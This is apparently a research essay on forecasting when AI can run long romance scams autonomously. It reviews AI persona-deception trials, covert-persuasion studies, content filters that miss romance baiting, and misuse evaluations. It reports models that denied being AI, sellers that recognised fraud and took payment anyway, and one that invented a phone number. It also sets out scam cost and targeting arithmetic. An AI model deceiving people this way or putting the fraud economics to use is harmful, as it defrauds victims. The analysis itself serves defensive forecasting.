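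In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

The horizon must double 4.9 times to go from 16 minutes to 8 hours, which takes 39 months at the first rate and 23 months at the second. METR was already listing Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so a forecaster using the faster rate would have expected an 8-hour horizon in about August 2027. But less than a year after Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of them.

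The February estimate had seemed robust because leaving out any one model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and it was close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's software data. Such checks show that no single past result is driving the trend, but they can't rule out a sudden change in it. There were also only six long tasks, and a different six might have delayed the apparent jump.

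Without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, in which Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured the effect of the token budget. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget raised the horizon by as much as about ten months of progress would. An evaluator who tests with a small budget will therefore forecast a threshold later than a criminal with a larger budget could reach it.

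AISI's cyber ranges come closer to measuring coherence length than either set of short tasks. A range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. The range called "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, and AISI records how many the model completes as it uses more tokens, up to 100 million. The result shows how far the model gets in one continuous effort, much like the message at which a con breaks down. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

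Attacking a network differs from running a con in important ways. If an attack on one machine fails, the model can usually try another way in, and it doesn't have to give the same name it gave yesterday. AISI also gives the model access to the network at the start, and nobody defends the network. A victim who asks Ella for a video call, or mentions her to a sceptical daughter, is more like an active defender.

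The cyber horizons got the general direction of progress right but did not predict its pace. They doubled within months under every method AISI tried, and the two models that completed nearly all the short tasks also did well on a much longer exercise. AISI adds that its evidence can't show when AI will reach a particular capability threshold or how well it would do against defended systems, which are the two things a bank or police force would most want to know. A fraud forecast would have less evidence to draw on, since fraud has neither a set of expert-timed tasks nor an equivalent of the cyber ranges.

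### The two measures side by side

| | Coherence length | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Messages or elapsed time until the first unrepaired slip | Time a human expert needs for the task |
| Domain | Conversation under a persona; existing tests use role-play, chats or simulated businesses | Mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity |
| Data series | None that counts messages; the nearest series is in dollars | Models since 2019, with several changes of tasks |
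| Saturation | The best models finish a simulated year without breaking down; for backstories, unknown | Above 16 hours on METR's old tasks; the new ones rely mostly on estimated times |
| Dependence on scaffold | Probably high, because notes replace memory | Small when METR changed its software; large for the token budget |
| Fit to fraud | Direct, if the test includes an attentive partner and repair | Indirect: no conversation partner, little background, automatic marking |

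When METR moved its tests to different scaffolding software, o3's time horizon went from 116 minutes to 119 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 56 to 57. But both scaffolds were fairly basic, and each task fitted into a single session. In MerchantBench, a scaffold with memory and planning tools made a large difference. A scaffold probably matters more when the model has to carry information from one month to the next, as it would in a con.

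If models with long time horizons also had long coherence lengths, a forecaster could use METR's series and ignore these differences. There is hardly any evidence on whether they do. No published study appears to score a group of models on both measures, so the only option is to look for models that appear in separate results for each.

Claude Opus 4.6 earned the most in YC-Bench, the simulated start-up, and also had the longest METR time horizon in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra leads Vending-Bench 2, and its horizon is about a work week. These two cases suggest that the strongest models do well on both measures. But scores on the business tests depend on trading skill as well as coherence, and METR's horizon probably reflects general ability, so this could be entirely because the best models are good at most things.

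The persona results show the opposite pattern. Claude Opus 4.1, which had a horizon of about two hours on METR's first set of tasks, barely drifted in ContextEcho, whereas Claude Opus 5 drifted much more. Opus 5 almost certainly has the longer horizon, since Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours. In this pair, the model with the longer horizon had the less stable manner, although a stable manner is not the same as a consistent backstory.

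None of these three comparisons uses a true coherence length. A proper test would score at least five models from the same few months on both measures. Two unrelated measures would rank three models in the same order one time in six, but five models only one time in 120. Using models of different ages would make any two measures seem to agree, because newer models tend to score higher on almost everything.

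## Trials of sustained deception and persuasion

Forecasting fraud from either coherence length or the time horizon assumes that a fraudster gains by prolonging a conversation. An AI that breaks down after a week will miss most of the profit if trust keeps building for three months. But if trust stops growing after a few days, the minimum coherence length, m, could be far lower than the duration of today's scams suggests. In trials, AI has deceived or persuaded real people over periods from ten minutes to several weeks, but hardly any of these trials compared longer contact with shorter.

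### A week of texting

The trial closest to a long con is a seven-day experiment in which Gressel and colleagues simulated the Line. They recruited volunteers from a university community and its contacts. Of the 32 who began the main study, 10 dropped out, leaving 22 people from 12 countries. Each participant texted two partners, one human and one AI, on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day each. Participants believed that both partners were human and that the study was about how people form relationships online. The researchers told them the truth at the end.

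The human partners worked at the university and had six hours of training in tactics from scam playbooks. The AI ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which are now well behind the best models. It worked from summaries of earlier days, an agenda for that day and the most recent messages, so the scaffold provided much of its consistency.

At the end of the week, participants filled in three standard questionnaires about trust and connection. Overall, they trusted the AI more than the person (p = 0.007, so chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and felt connection. The difference in reliability ratings, which factual consistency seems most likely to affect, could be due to chance (p = 0.076). The AI probably gained trust more by being warm and attentive than by staying consistent.

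On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (roughly ten people) and the human partners persuaded 18% (roughly four). The two partners recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle, so the app itself may explain some of the gap. The p-value depends on how many people agreed to both requests. It is about 0.03 if all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, and about 0.18 if none of them did.

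The AI recovered easily from slips such as forgetting a participant's name, but the evidence is anecdotal and doesn't include counts, so the slip rates for the repair model can't be estimated from it. Some participants briefly suspected that their partner was an AI, mostly because it knew so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human.

When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, in which people reinterpret oddities once they know the answer. Participants may also have noticed the oddities at the time but had no reason to act on them. If so, the persona lasted a week partly because nobody had suggested it might be an AI, and a sceptical relative could have ended the deception sooner.

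The experiment can't show whether the week was necessary, because every participant got the request on day seven and none got it on day one or from a stranger. Participants typically sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, which was readily available and restarted the conversation after long silences. The amount of attention may have mattered more than the number of days.

Other limits affect how far the result applies to real scams. The sample was small and probably more digitally literate than most victims. The human partners were trained amateurs, without a professional scammer's months of practice. Participants had agreed to chat every day, whereas a real target can stop replying. Some participants dropped out because they lost interest, which would count as a failure in a real scam. Installing an app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. The study ended after seven days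 to limit the emotional attachment that participants might form, so it did not test whether the AI would have failed later.

### Content filters and the same kind of conversation

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether automatic filters would detect a romance-baiting scam before anyone asked for money. For ethical reasons they could not send real scam conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long dialogues covering the Hook and the Line. Three experts on these scams checked 40% of the dialogues. The researchers then ran every message through filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google.

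None of the filters correctly identified any romance-baiting dialogues. Meta's filter flagged 98% of simulated tax scams and 76% of simulated e-commerce scams, in which the scammer makes threats or demands money. In the Hook and Line stages of romance baiting, most messages are friendly small talk, and the filters judged each message separately.

OpenAI's filter flagged 19% of the romance-baiting dialogues, compared with 0.4% of ordinary chats. The researchers counted all of these as false alarms because the flagged messages were harmless. For example, the filter classified an affectionate joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. The higher rate may be due to the teasing tone or the number of messages in a week-long dialogue.

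Filters of this kind give a fraudster little reason to keep a con short. Gressel and colleagues propose tools that monitor the whole conversation for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investment. A longer con would still benefit the fraudster, but each extra week would give the defender more evidence.

Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept up an assigned human persona in all 300 attempts when asked outright whether they were AI. But each attempt was a new session, so the result doesn't show how the models would respond after a month of conversation.

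### Eight weeks of covert argument

A much larger trial suggests that long campaigns are less effective. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 American voters who had already used the researchers' own chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them also had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

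Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. If participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

The covert group received very little persuasion, though. The chatbot never raised the subject with 40% of its members, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy. Participants averaged 3.0 conversations containing arguments for the policy or 1.8 containing arguments against it, depending on their group. Sentences naming the policy totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. A romance scammer writes every day and can choose the subject,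 so a few passing remarks over two months are a poor model of the Line.

Low exposure doesn't fully explain why the covert arguments had so little effect. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who did receive them at 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. They also used participants' earlier chats to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, yet the top third's opinions moved no further. This comparison is the closest thing to a test of whether more contact works better, although the two groups differed by only about one conversation. Weekly surveys also showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

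Average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the four weeks before the covert arguments began, which gives a rough idea of how quickly ordinary use builds trust. The covert arguments had somewhat more effect on people who trusted the chatbot, but the difference could easily be chance. People in the covert persuasion group were slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

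The people who had the open conversation were closer to the victims of a long con in that they spent 12 weeks with a helpful assistant before facing a direct attempt at persuasion. Velez and colleagues separately tested a single persuasive conversation on the same policy with people who had never used the platform. It moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another, so 12 weeks of familiarity did not visibly make the assistant more persuasive. But the two samples differed, and the final conversation in the main trial took place inside a survey, so participants may not have felt that they were talking to the assistant they knew.

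The eight weeks of this trial are also not a measure of the chatbot's coherence length, because the chatbot had no invented past to keep consistent and the software gave it its hidden instructions in each conversation.

### Opinions and actions

A scammer needs the victim to install something or send money, and a change in the victim's opinion may be a poor predictor of either. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults on behalf of real petitions. The chats averaged seven minutes. In the second of two experiments, they raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points compared with AI chats about something neutral. Signing required giving a name and email address on a separate website.

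The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Instructing the models to supply facts was effective at changing opinions but produced the fewest signatures.

This result does not prove that opinions and actions are unrelated, because all eight strategies raised signing by 16 to 24 points, and a correlation is hard to detect when one quantity barely varies. It is still a good reason not to use the one-point shift in the eight-week trial to estimate how a long campaign would affect compliance. Opinions also moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signatures rose mainly among people who did. Scam compounds drop doubtful targets early, so the people they spend months on are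 probably more like the petition's existing supporters.

The best evidence on persuading people to give money comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional fundraisers from a company that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. Participants, who were not told whether their partner was human, chatted for a median of ten minutes and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the fundraisers by 7p.

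The AI was thus about three times as effective as the professionals after ten minutes, and about two and a half times as effective as the amateurs in the seven-day experiment. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but there is no sign that the AI's advantage takes a week to appear. The charity was genuine and the money had just come from the researchers, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly a stranger could obtain someone's savings.

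About four and a half months after the ten-minute chats, Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI's chat nor the fundraisers' had a detectable effect on how much they gave. In the same paper's experiments on political opinions, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. One conversation may be enough to get one small payment, but a romance-baiting scam depends on the victim paying repeatedly, so longer coherence may matter more for keeping the victim paying than for getting the first payment. The paper leaves open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

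Much of the AI's advantage in the opinion experiments seems to have come from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. An AI posing as a person must write under similar restrictions. The AI in the seven-day experiment also sent short, delayed messages and still earned more trust than its human counterparts, so its advantage there must have come from something else. Several participants praised it as a good listener.

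### Scammers who thought the AI was a victim

AI posing as a scam victim has kept up false identities with scammers for longer than a week. Spokoyny and colleagues used AI personas to keep scammers talking, and the personas had jobs, families and finances to keep consistent. In most conversations, the scammer asked questions to check that the other person was real, and in 20% the scammer asked for a selfie. More than half of the conversations that lasted at least ten turns still reached 26 messages.

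As in the seven-day experiment, some of the consistency came from the scaffold. In early pilots, the personas wished scammers good morning in the evening and ignored gaps of several days, until the researchers gave the model the local time. People also approved the first exchanges with each scammer, checked again at least every ten scammer messages, and could rewrite the replies. It is therefore unclear how long the AI would have lasted without this help.

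*Send to which account?* better shows how much the human help mattered. For 120 days of that trial, staff read the AI's emails before sending them but didn't change them. For another 34 days they could edit the emails but left 69% untouched. By the paper's measure, scammers who replied revealed a bank account or similar details in 31% of exchanges without editing and 34% with it. Editing apparently made little difference, at least in exchanges that averaged only about 13 messages.

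Exchanges in which the scammer revealed an account averaged 23 messages, and the others averaged 7. This difference is weaker evidence than it appears that longer conversations get more out of people, since success itself lengthened the exchanges to some extent. The median disclosure came after only eight turns, while the median successful exchange had 18 messages. Much of the extra length therefore came after the disclosure, presumably because the scammer was waiting to be paid. Many of the short exchanges probably ended because the scammer lost interest.

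The same problem will affect any study of real scam transcripts. If targets who lose money have exchanged more messages than those who don't, the messages may have built trust, or people inclined to trust may have kept replying. Only a trial that randomizes the timing of the request can distinguish these explanations.

Scammers are also easier to deceive than victims. They want the other person to be real, and they lose only some time if they are wrong. A scammer handling dozens of chats may not remember the personal details each persona gave. The longest conversation that Spokoyny and colleagues recorded lasted 46 days, but it shows only that an AI with human support can satisfy a motivated listener for that long.

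### Knowing how far a scam has progressed

A model could keep Ella's facts straight for months and still ask for money too early. In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow the progress of a scam. They used AI to reconstruct 11,573 conversations from victims' reports to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. At each turn, a model had to estimate the probability that the scam was about to enter its last stage, when the scammer might demand payment.

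The score is the probability that a model rates a turn near the end as riskier than an earlier one, so guessing gives 50%. Four general-purpose language models scored between 63% and 70%. A simple formula that used only the turn number scored 78%. BERT, a much older and smaller language model that the researchers trained on these conversations, scored 83%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the general-purpose models, because only the formula was fitted to data on how long these conversations usually last. None of the four models was among the strongest available by late 2026. In a second test, models predicted the scammer's remaining moves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 79% of them when it could list any number of moves, but only 64% when it had to list exactly as many as there were.

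An AI running a scam would make the demand itself, so it would need to judge whether the victim was ready, not guess when the demand was coming. A victim's summary written afterwards is a poor record of that readiness. The results of Sun and colleagues suggest that timing may be a separate skill from coherence, but their test wasn't designed to show whether an AI scammer would lack that skill.

### Which durations researchers have tested

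| Trial | Duration | Did the AI keep up a false identity? | Human help for the AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donations (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Median of 10 minutes | No long backstory to maintain | None during the chat | Small real donations |
| Simulated Line (Gressel and colleagues) | 7 days | Yes | Monitoring for safety | Trust, installing an app |
| Covert argument (Velez and colleagues) | 8 weeks | No, users knew it was an AI | None during the chats | Opinions |
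| Posing as a victim (Spokoyny and colleagues) | Average of 7.8 days, maximum of 46 | Yes | Approval and editing | How far the scammer went |
| Posing as a victim (*Send to which account?*) | Average of about 11 days, maximum of 139 | Yes | Review, some editing | Account details |

The longest controlled test in which an AI kept up a persona with an unsuspecting person, and nobody rewrote its messages, lasted seven days. The longer conversations with scammers are evidence that a false identity can last for weeks, although the 139-day exchange was mostly silence. None of these trials tested whether an AI could keep up a persona by itself for one to three months, the period that matters most for romance-baiting, or whether a person would make a large payment at the end.

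To find out whether duration matters, researchers could repeat the seven-day experiment with the same AI and app, and randomly assign each participant to get the request on day one, day three or day seven. If compliance were 30% on day one and 46% on day seven, they would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To measure coherence length over months, they could tell participants that the character is an AI and pay them to catch its contradictions. This would avoid deceiving anyone, but people looking for mistakes would probably find more of them than a victim who had fallen in love.

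## Cost, safeguards and access to models

An AI that could play Ella for three months without a slip would still earn nothing if the victim's bank stopped every transfer. Coherence opens a category of fraud only when nothing else keeps it closed. If T is the date at which a fraud becomes worthwhile for a particular group, then roughly

T = max(T_coherence, T_cost, T_model, T_accounts, T_money)

Each term is the date when one condition is met: the AI stays coherent for long enough, its conversations are cheap enough, the group can get a capable model that doesn't refuse, the group can keep its accounts open, and the group can collect the money. The latest date marks the binding constraint, so coherence length can forecast the misuse threshold by itself only if T_coherence is the latest.

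The obstacles aren't independent, since a lower price can make up for poor coherence. To find the binding constraint, a forecaster has to express all the obstacles in money, change one at a time, and see which change turns a loss into a profit.

### The break-even condition

A fraud pays if

p × V > c + F/N + r × K

Here p is the chance that a conversation ends in payment, V is the average take, and c is the cost of the conversation. F is the fixed costs, such as software and a fake investment site, which the group spreads over N conversations. The last term is the risk of being caught, where r is the chance that a conversation leads to arrests or seizures and K is what the group would then lose.

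Coherence affects p, because the AI has to reach the request for money without an unrepaired slip and the victim then has to agree. If m is the number of messages required and q is the share of coherent cons that end in payment,

p = S(m) × q

It also affects c, since a con that collapses in the first week costs much less than one that runs for three months.

The example here is the hypothetical 2,700-message con, run from start to finish by one AI. Andon Labs reported a cost of $104 for a year of Vending-Bench 2 with GPT-6 Sol, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so each message costs 1.7 to 3.5 cents. For the con's proceeds, CQUniversity's *Love-bombing and pig-butchering* gives an average loss of about A$8,360 across the 3,432 romance scams that Australians reported in 2025, or about US$5,400 if an Australian dollar is worth 65 US cents. The table uses the repair model's two illustrative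 hazards, in which the AI leaves either one slip in ten or one slip in 50 unrepaired.

| | Hazard 0.002 per message | Hazard 0.0004 per message |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying coherent for 2,700 messages | 0.45% | 34% |
| Average messages before the con ends | 498 | 1,651 |
| Model cost per con started | $9–17 | $29–57 |
| Share of coherent cons that must end in payment to cover the model cost | 35–71% | 1.6–3.1% |
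| Hourly labour cost at which a human-run con costs the same | $43–85 | $1.90–3.70 |

Cutting the hazard to a fifth reduces the share of targets who have to pay by a factor of about 23. In the first column, coherence is probably the binding constraint, because few fraudsters could expect a third of their coherent cons to end with the target handing over thousands of dollars. In the second column, the AI needs only a few successes per hundred coherent cons, so further gains in coherence matter much less than other obstacles.

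The last row assumes that a person spends 45 hours on the con and makes no mistakes. A rough price for that labour is the minimum wage Cambodia's labour ministry set for garment workers for 2025, which was $208 a month, or about $1 an hour for 26 eight-hour days. At that rate people would be cheaper than the AI in the second column, which fits the insiders' view that trafficked labour cost less. But a compound also pays for guards, food, buildings and recruiters. GPT-6 Sol is also a leading closed model, and a cheaper model could reverse the result.

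An AI would be much more likely to complete a shorter con. According to Kinetz, Koorimannil's instructions gave him four days to make each victim fall in love. At 30 messages a day, that is 120 messages. Even with a hazard of 0.002 per message, an AI would have a 79% chance of getting through them.

Fixed costs and risk can easily exceed the cost of the model. If a group spends $10,000 on its set-up, that adds $1 per conversation over 10,000 conversations but $100 per conversation over 100, so automation favours large groups or people who buy a ready-made service. If an arrest would cost the group $1 million and one conversation in 10,000 leads to an arrest, the risk adds another $100 per conversation.

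Gressel and colleagues describe the human-run business as increasingly exposed to law enforcement. An AI that replaced most of the staff would leave fewer people to arrest or to testify, but it wouldn't remove the risk. In October 2026, Money Talks News' *Romance Scammers Stole $9M From Elderly to Buy Jewels, Lamborghini* reported that twin brothers from Ghana and an American woman had admitted to a dating-app scheme that used AI-driven video and had victims in 25 states, Germany and Austria.

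### Whom a fraudster can afford to pursue

Herley's 2012 paper, *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?*, explains how the cost of conversation determines which people a fraudster pursues. Sending a million emails costs very little, but somebody has to answer the replies. Herley treats a person who replies and never pays as a false positive, like a healthy patient whom a medical test flags as ill. The fraudster's profit is

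profit = G × (payers who reply) − C × (non-payers who reply)

where G is the gain from a payer and C is the cost of a fruitless conversation.

Suppose that 100 people in a million would eventually pay, each worth $2,000 to the fraudster. A crude story about a Nigerian prince draws replies from 50 of them and from 100 people who will never pay. A more plausible story draws replies from 90 payers and 10,000 non-payers. If each fruitless conversation costs $20 in labour, the fraudster earns $98,000 with the crude story and loses $20,000 with the plausible one. If it costs 30 cents, the fraudster earns just under $100,000 with the crude story and $177,000 with the plausible one. With these invented numbers, the plausible story becomes more profitable once a fruitless conversation costs less than about $8.

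The arithmetic supports Schneier and Raghavan's point that scammers with cheap models could afford to talk to sceptics too. Cheap conversation also weakens defences that use automated "victims" to waste scammers' time, because a scammer loses less when a model is doing the talking.

However, sceptics are harder to deceive. If the hazard is 0.001 per message for victims who ask few questions and 0.01 for those who ask many, as in the earlier illustration, an AI would stay coherent over 750 messages with 47% of the first group and 0.05% of the second. A fall in price can therefore make coherence more important, because the targets who become affordable are the ones most likely to notice a contradiction.

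### What *Cheap Date?* measured

*Cheap Date?* examines whether an AI agent could undercut the workers in a scam centre. Francis, Bright and Gallacher, of the company pattrn.ai, built a synthetic online environment with a dating site, a social network and webmail. According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), they gave 19 models ten attempts each. An attempt succeeded if the agent sent an email that asked for a bank transfer and included payment details. Human reviewers checked the system's judgments about whether agents had completed their tasks.

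Only 21 of the 190 attempts succeeded, all with open models. Safeguards generally stopped the leading closed models, and some of the smallest models couldn't finish, so the saving of more than 90% over human labour applies only to mid-sized open models.

Successful runs with open models cost about 20 cents on average, and EconoTimes reports an average of about 30 cents per run. If the second figure covers all 190 runs, the total was $57, or $2.71 per success. A criminal would soon stop paying for models that fail, so their cost per success would probably be well below $2.71. It would still likely be above 20 cents unless the chosen model almost never fails.

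The paper is better evidence about price and refusals than about coherence. The targets were synthetic profiles that Francis and colleagues programmed to comply, so q was in effect 100% and no agent had to persuade a doubtful person. No money was transferred. The researchers left longer interactions, less compliant targets, account bans and mixed teams of people and AI for future tests, and each of these would raise the cost or lower the success rate.

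The 20-cent price also won't rise in proportion to the length of the con. A model with no notes has to reread the whole conversation before each reply, so if messages average 40 tokens, a 2,700-message con requires it to process about 146 million tokens. If the scaffold instead passes on 3,000 tokens of notes and recent messages each time, the total is about 8 million. Good notes therefore save money as well as help the model stay coherent, although developers' discounts for repeated text would reduce the savings.

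The safeguards held, but the attempt to get past them was fairly simple. The researchers used the same set-up for every model and did not try to jailbreak any of them (trick a model out of its safety training).

### Whether safeguards or capability set the limit

A much shorter scam got past the safeguards of several leading models. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten hosted models play a seller who offers free patio furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The instructions never used the word "scam". The same model also played the buyer, with four levels of suspicion. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%), usually by the third turn, and running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment.

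Grok 4.7 refused every time. Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed to payment on delivery, which defeated the scam, but GPT-6.1 Sol Pro obtained a payment in 90 of its 120 conversations. In 133 conversations across models, the seller recognised the likely fraud and took the money anyway.

The results of *Cheap Date?* and Squire need not conflict. An openly stated romance scam gives a model more reason to refuse than a furniture sale does, and some of Squire's sellers persuaded themselves that the sale was honest. A forecaster should therefore estimate T_model separately for each kind of fraud. The long con might be harder for a model to refuse than *Cheap Date?* suggests, because most of its messages look like ordinary friendship, which is also why automatic filters failed to detect it.

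Suspicion, and clearly not coherence, was the constraint in this scam, as only five of the 1,200 conversations ended with nothing settled. When the model played along, the three more trusting buyers paid 87% to 92% of the time, whereas the guarded buyer, who wanted evidence of a traceable person, paid 21%. Kimi K3 gave that buyer an invented phone number in 16 conversations and was paid in all 16. Both sides were told they could only use the chat, so the buyer couldn't call the number. A real scammer would have needed a working phone, and Squire left accounts and payments out of the test.

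*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, published by AISI in February 2026, seems at first to be more direct evidence against the coherence hypothesis. AISI worked with police and policy experts to write sequences of 12 questions that a criminal might ask while preparing a romance scam, an impersonation of a chief executive or an identity theft. Some versions stated the criminal purpose and others gave an innocent one. AISI put them to 14 models and collected 20,088 responses. An AI judge scored each response from 1 (a refusal) to 6 on two scales, including "actionability", which measured how close the response came to something a criminal could use immediately.

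On actionability, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information. Only 5.6% scored 4 or more, the level at which material is ready to use, but the share was 22.5% for models retrained to remove their safeguards. The choice of model mattered more than the type of fraud or the supposed skill of the criminal, and the highest predicted score went to an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion parameters.

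The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* concludes that safety training, rather than capability, determines the risk, because scores varied with safety training but showed no similar trend with model size, newer versions or extended reasoning. If that held for all AI-run fraud, a forecaster could ignore coherence length and track how easily criminals can get uncensored models.

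But the test measured how well models helped a human fraudster. The questions were fixed in advance, whatever the model answered, and no victim took part. A model had to handle only 12 exchanges, so one that stays coherent for 5,000 messages had no visible advantage over one that stays coherent for 50. The top of the scale required a tool that could carry out tasks with little or no human direction. Hardly any response scored that high, which AISI attributes to limits on what the models could do, so capability did seem to matter at that level.

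An uncensored 8-billion-parameter model could give a criminal useful text, but in *Cheap Date?* very small models couldn't run the scam by themselves. This also suggests that a model with its safeguards removed will comply with a request but may still be unable to carry it out.

The missing trend is also weaker evidence than it looks, because developers tend to improve safeguards and capability together. A newer model might refuse more often but be more dangerous if it complied. To separate these effects, AISI would need uncensored versions of models at several levels of capability, but its sample had only two uncensored models. One trend did appear among models that reason before answering, where responses that used more reasoning were more helpful to the criminal.

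AISI's results refute the idea that coherence length predicts every kind of AI-enabled fraud. For assisted misuse, safeguards explained far more than coherence length did. The results also undermine the strong reading of the hypothesis for any model with working safeguards, since such a model could pass the required coherence length years before criminals could use it. They do not show what happens once a group has a model that never refuses.

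### The lag of open-weight models

The easiest way to get such a model is to download one. A company that hosts a closed model can watch for suspicious use, close accounts and tighten the safeguards later. A developer can't do this with an open-weight model running on someone else's computers, and criminals can retrain the model or find an already retrained version. In the rule L(t) ≥ m, L(t) should therefore be the coherence length of the best model the group can get to cooperate, which may well be the best open-weight one.

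In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used general benchmark scores to estimate how far open-weight models trailed the best publicly available closed models as of 3 December. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. On cyber tasks, estimates of the lag range from about four to seven months, with Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) at the upper end.

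If coherence length doubled every six months and open models had the same lag in coherence, they would reach 71% of the best closed model's coherence length with a three-month lag and 45% with a seven-month lag. A bank that tracked only the closed models would get three to seven months of extra warning.

Nobody has measured the lag in coherence, though, and it could be longer or shorter. The largest open models also need expensive hardware, so a small group might use a mid-sized one that is further behind. But a group might not have to wait for an open model. GPT-6.1 Sol Pro, which is closed, ran the furniture scam without a jailbreak, so the lag may be close to zero for frauds that look like ordinary business.

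### Accounts, faces and money

A group with a cheap and coherent enough model that doesn't refuse its requests still has to reach victims and collect money from them. CNA's *They did actually feel real* (2026) describes a Chinese studio, which Anthropic discovered, that ran more than 20 versions of a dating app for American users. Three in four profiles were AI, and the studio hired real people mainly for video calls, so text was apparently no longer the main use for human labour there. The studio also ran the apps itself, so it didn't risk a dating site banning its personas.

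Most fraudsters depend on other companies' platforms, and a ban ends a conversation as surely as a contradiction does. If the risk of a ban is independent of the risk of a slip, a forecaster can simply add the two hazards, as long as both are small:

total hazard ≈ hazard from slips + hazard from bans

Suppose the hazard from slips is 0.0004, as in the second column of the earlier table, and bans add 0.001 per message, so that an account lasts about 1,000 messages on average before a ban. The chance of completing a 2,700-message con falls from 34% to 2.3%. Halving the hazard from slips would raise it only to 3.9%, while halving the hazard from bans would raise it to 8.8%. In this case platform detection limits the fraudster more than slips do, and a forecaster watching coherence length would keep predicting a breakthrough that doesn't happen. A fraudster can reduce the risk of a ban by moving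 the victim to another app early, as some scammers do within days.

AI may also be making accounts easier to keep. The security company Human Security warned that AI is greatly lowering the barriers to running scam phone farms, collections of phones that let one operator control many accounts (Muncaster, 2026, *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem*). Human Security sells protection against this kind of abuse, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, but if it is right, T_accounts is getting closer too.

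Banks and crypto exchanges can reduce V by stopping payments. Suppose the hazard is 0.0004, there are no bans, and one coherent con in ten ends in an attempted payment of $5,400. The expected take is then about $184 per con started, against a model cost of $29 to $57. Banks would have to stop between 69% and 84% of the money to make the con unprofitable on model costs alone. When conversation cost more, blocking a smaller share would have been enough.

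Laundering can also limit how much a group steals in a way that prices don't reflect. If a group's launderers can handle only $1 million a month, the group can take $5,400 from only about 185 victims a month, however many conversations its AI can keep going. A more coherent model might then let the group cut staff but not steal more money.

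## Comparing the indicator with recorded crime

If coherence was the last obstacle to a kind of fraud, criminals should have automated that fraud soon after AI could stay coherent for long enough. A forecaster can check this by finding two dates for each category: when a public test first showed AI managing the required length, and when someone first documented autonomous misuse in that category. Then

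lead = date of first autonomous use − date of first successful test

A positive lead means that the test gave some warning, and the leads should be similar from one category to the next.

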